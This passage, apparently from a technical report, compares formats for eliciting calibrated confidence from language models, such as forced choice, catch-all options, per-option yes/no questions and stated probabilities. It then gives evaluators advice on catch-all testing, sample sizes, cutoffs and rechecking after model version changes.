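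| Forced choice | ECE of 0.028 when the right answer is usually listed, far too confident when it is missing | No, one added option moves the odds by 0.20 to 0.52 nats | Sums to 1 by design, but differs from yes/no answers by 0.09 | Well |
| Choice with a catch-all | Good on CLINC150, but the catch-all gets too little when the other options are close | Missing | Sums to 1 by design, other checks missing | Missing |
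| Yes/no per option | ECE of 0.052 for single questions and 0.168 for many labels | Yes, the odds move by 0.02 nats at most | Three labels sum to 1.14 | Well within a label, but 8.7 points less accurate than a list at choosing an answer |
| Stated probabilities | Poor, ECE of 0.32 to 0.54 | Missing for an added option | A statement and its negation miss a sum of 1 by 0.12 | Poorly, 0.57 to 0.67 |
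| Repeated sampling | Fair, ECE of 0.17 to 0.22 | Missing | Missing | Fairly well, 0.75 to 0.77 |
| Answering first, then rating | Poor, ECE of 0.28 to 0.55 | Missing | Often accepts rival answers too | Unevenly, 0.62 to 0.77 |

No format does well on every measure. Lists are better for choosing an answer, while separate yes/no questions are better for keeping the confidence estimate independent of the other options. Yes/no questions were also the most accurate format in Porcedda's tests of Jev. A sensible design would let the model choose from a list with a catch-all option, then ask a separate yes/no question about the chosen answer and use the probability from that question to decide whether to act. The yes/no question needs its own cutoff. Li and colleagues advise against mixing probabilities from different formats in one rule, and TypeSafe warns in its guidance against carrying a cutoff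 from one format to another.

### Advice for an evaluator

The first step is to fix the list of answer options, because the options, their wording and their order all affect the probabilities. A confidence of 0.9 on a list of four is therefore not the same measurement as 0.9 on a list of twelve. If the lists have to vary in length, researchers should check calibration separately for short and long ones. The published results should include the exact list and the probability of every option, so that others can renormalize or regroup them.

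Next, run the same questions with and without the catch-all, and with and without the right answer. Each of the four combinations measures something different:

| | Right answer on the list | Right answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| No catch-all | Ordinary accuracy and calibration | How confident the model is when every answer is wrong |
| With a catch-all | How often it wrongly rejects the list, and how far the odds among the other answers move | How often it notices that nothing fits |

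A test that omits the top right cell, where the right answer is missing and there is no catch-all, misses the main danger of forced choice. The bottom left cell, which offers a catch-all alongside the right answer, is also needed, because without it a model that always picks the catch-all looks perfect. The questions with the right answer removed need checking by hand or with a good filter, and their options should include close alternatives as well as unrelated ones. With about 100 questions per cell, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of 10 percentage points either way, and 400 questions halve that margin.

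Evaluators should test "I don't know" and "none of the above" in separate runs. When "I don't know" is an option, the prompt should state the scoring rule, and evaluators should report how many questions the model declined and how many of those it gets right when it has to choose an answer.

Evaluators should also vary the wording and position of the added option, since a result from a single phrase may reflect the phrase more than the model. Testing two or three wordings, each in the first, middle and last position, would show how much the result depends on these choices. Reporting the whole range of results is better than reporting only the best version, unless the evaluator picked that version on one set of questions and tested it on another. An unrelated extra option is a useful control, since adding any option can shift the model's probabilities slightly.

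Cutoffs should also be set on one group of questions and tested on another. The test set should have about the same share of questions without a valid answer as in actual use, or the evaluator should reweight the results to match. A cutoff tuned only on questions with a valid answer will be too lenient when some have none.

Finally, the evaluator should send some requests twice to measure noise. They should also rerun a fixed sample whenever the model's version changes, and at regular intervals in between, because the format that worked better for d1-ultra changed while the model's name stayed the same. These checks cost very little with a decision model, as Li and colleagues paid less than eight cents for all 3,360 of their calls to Jev.
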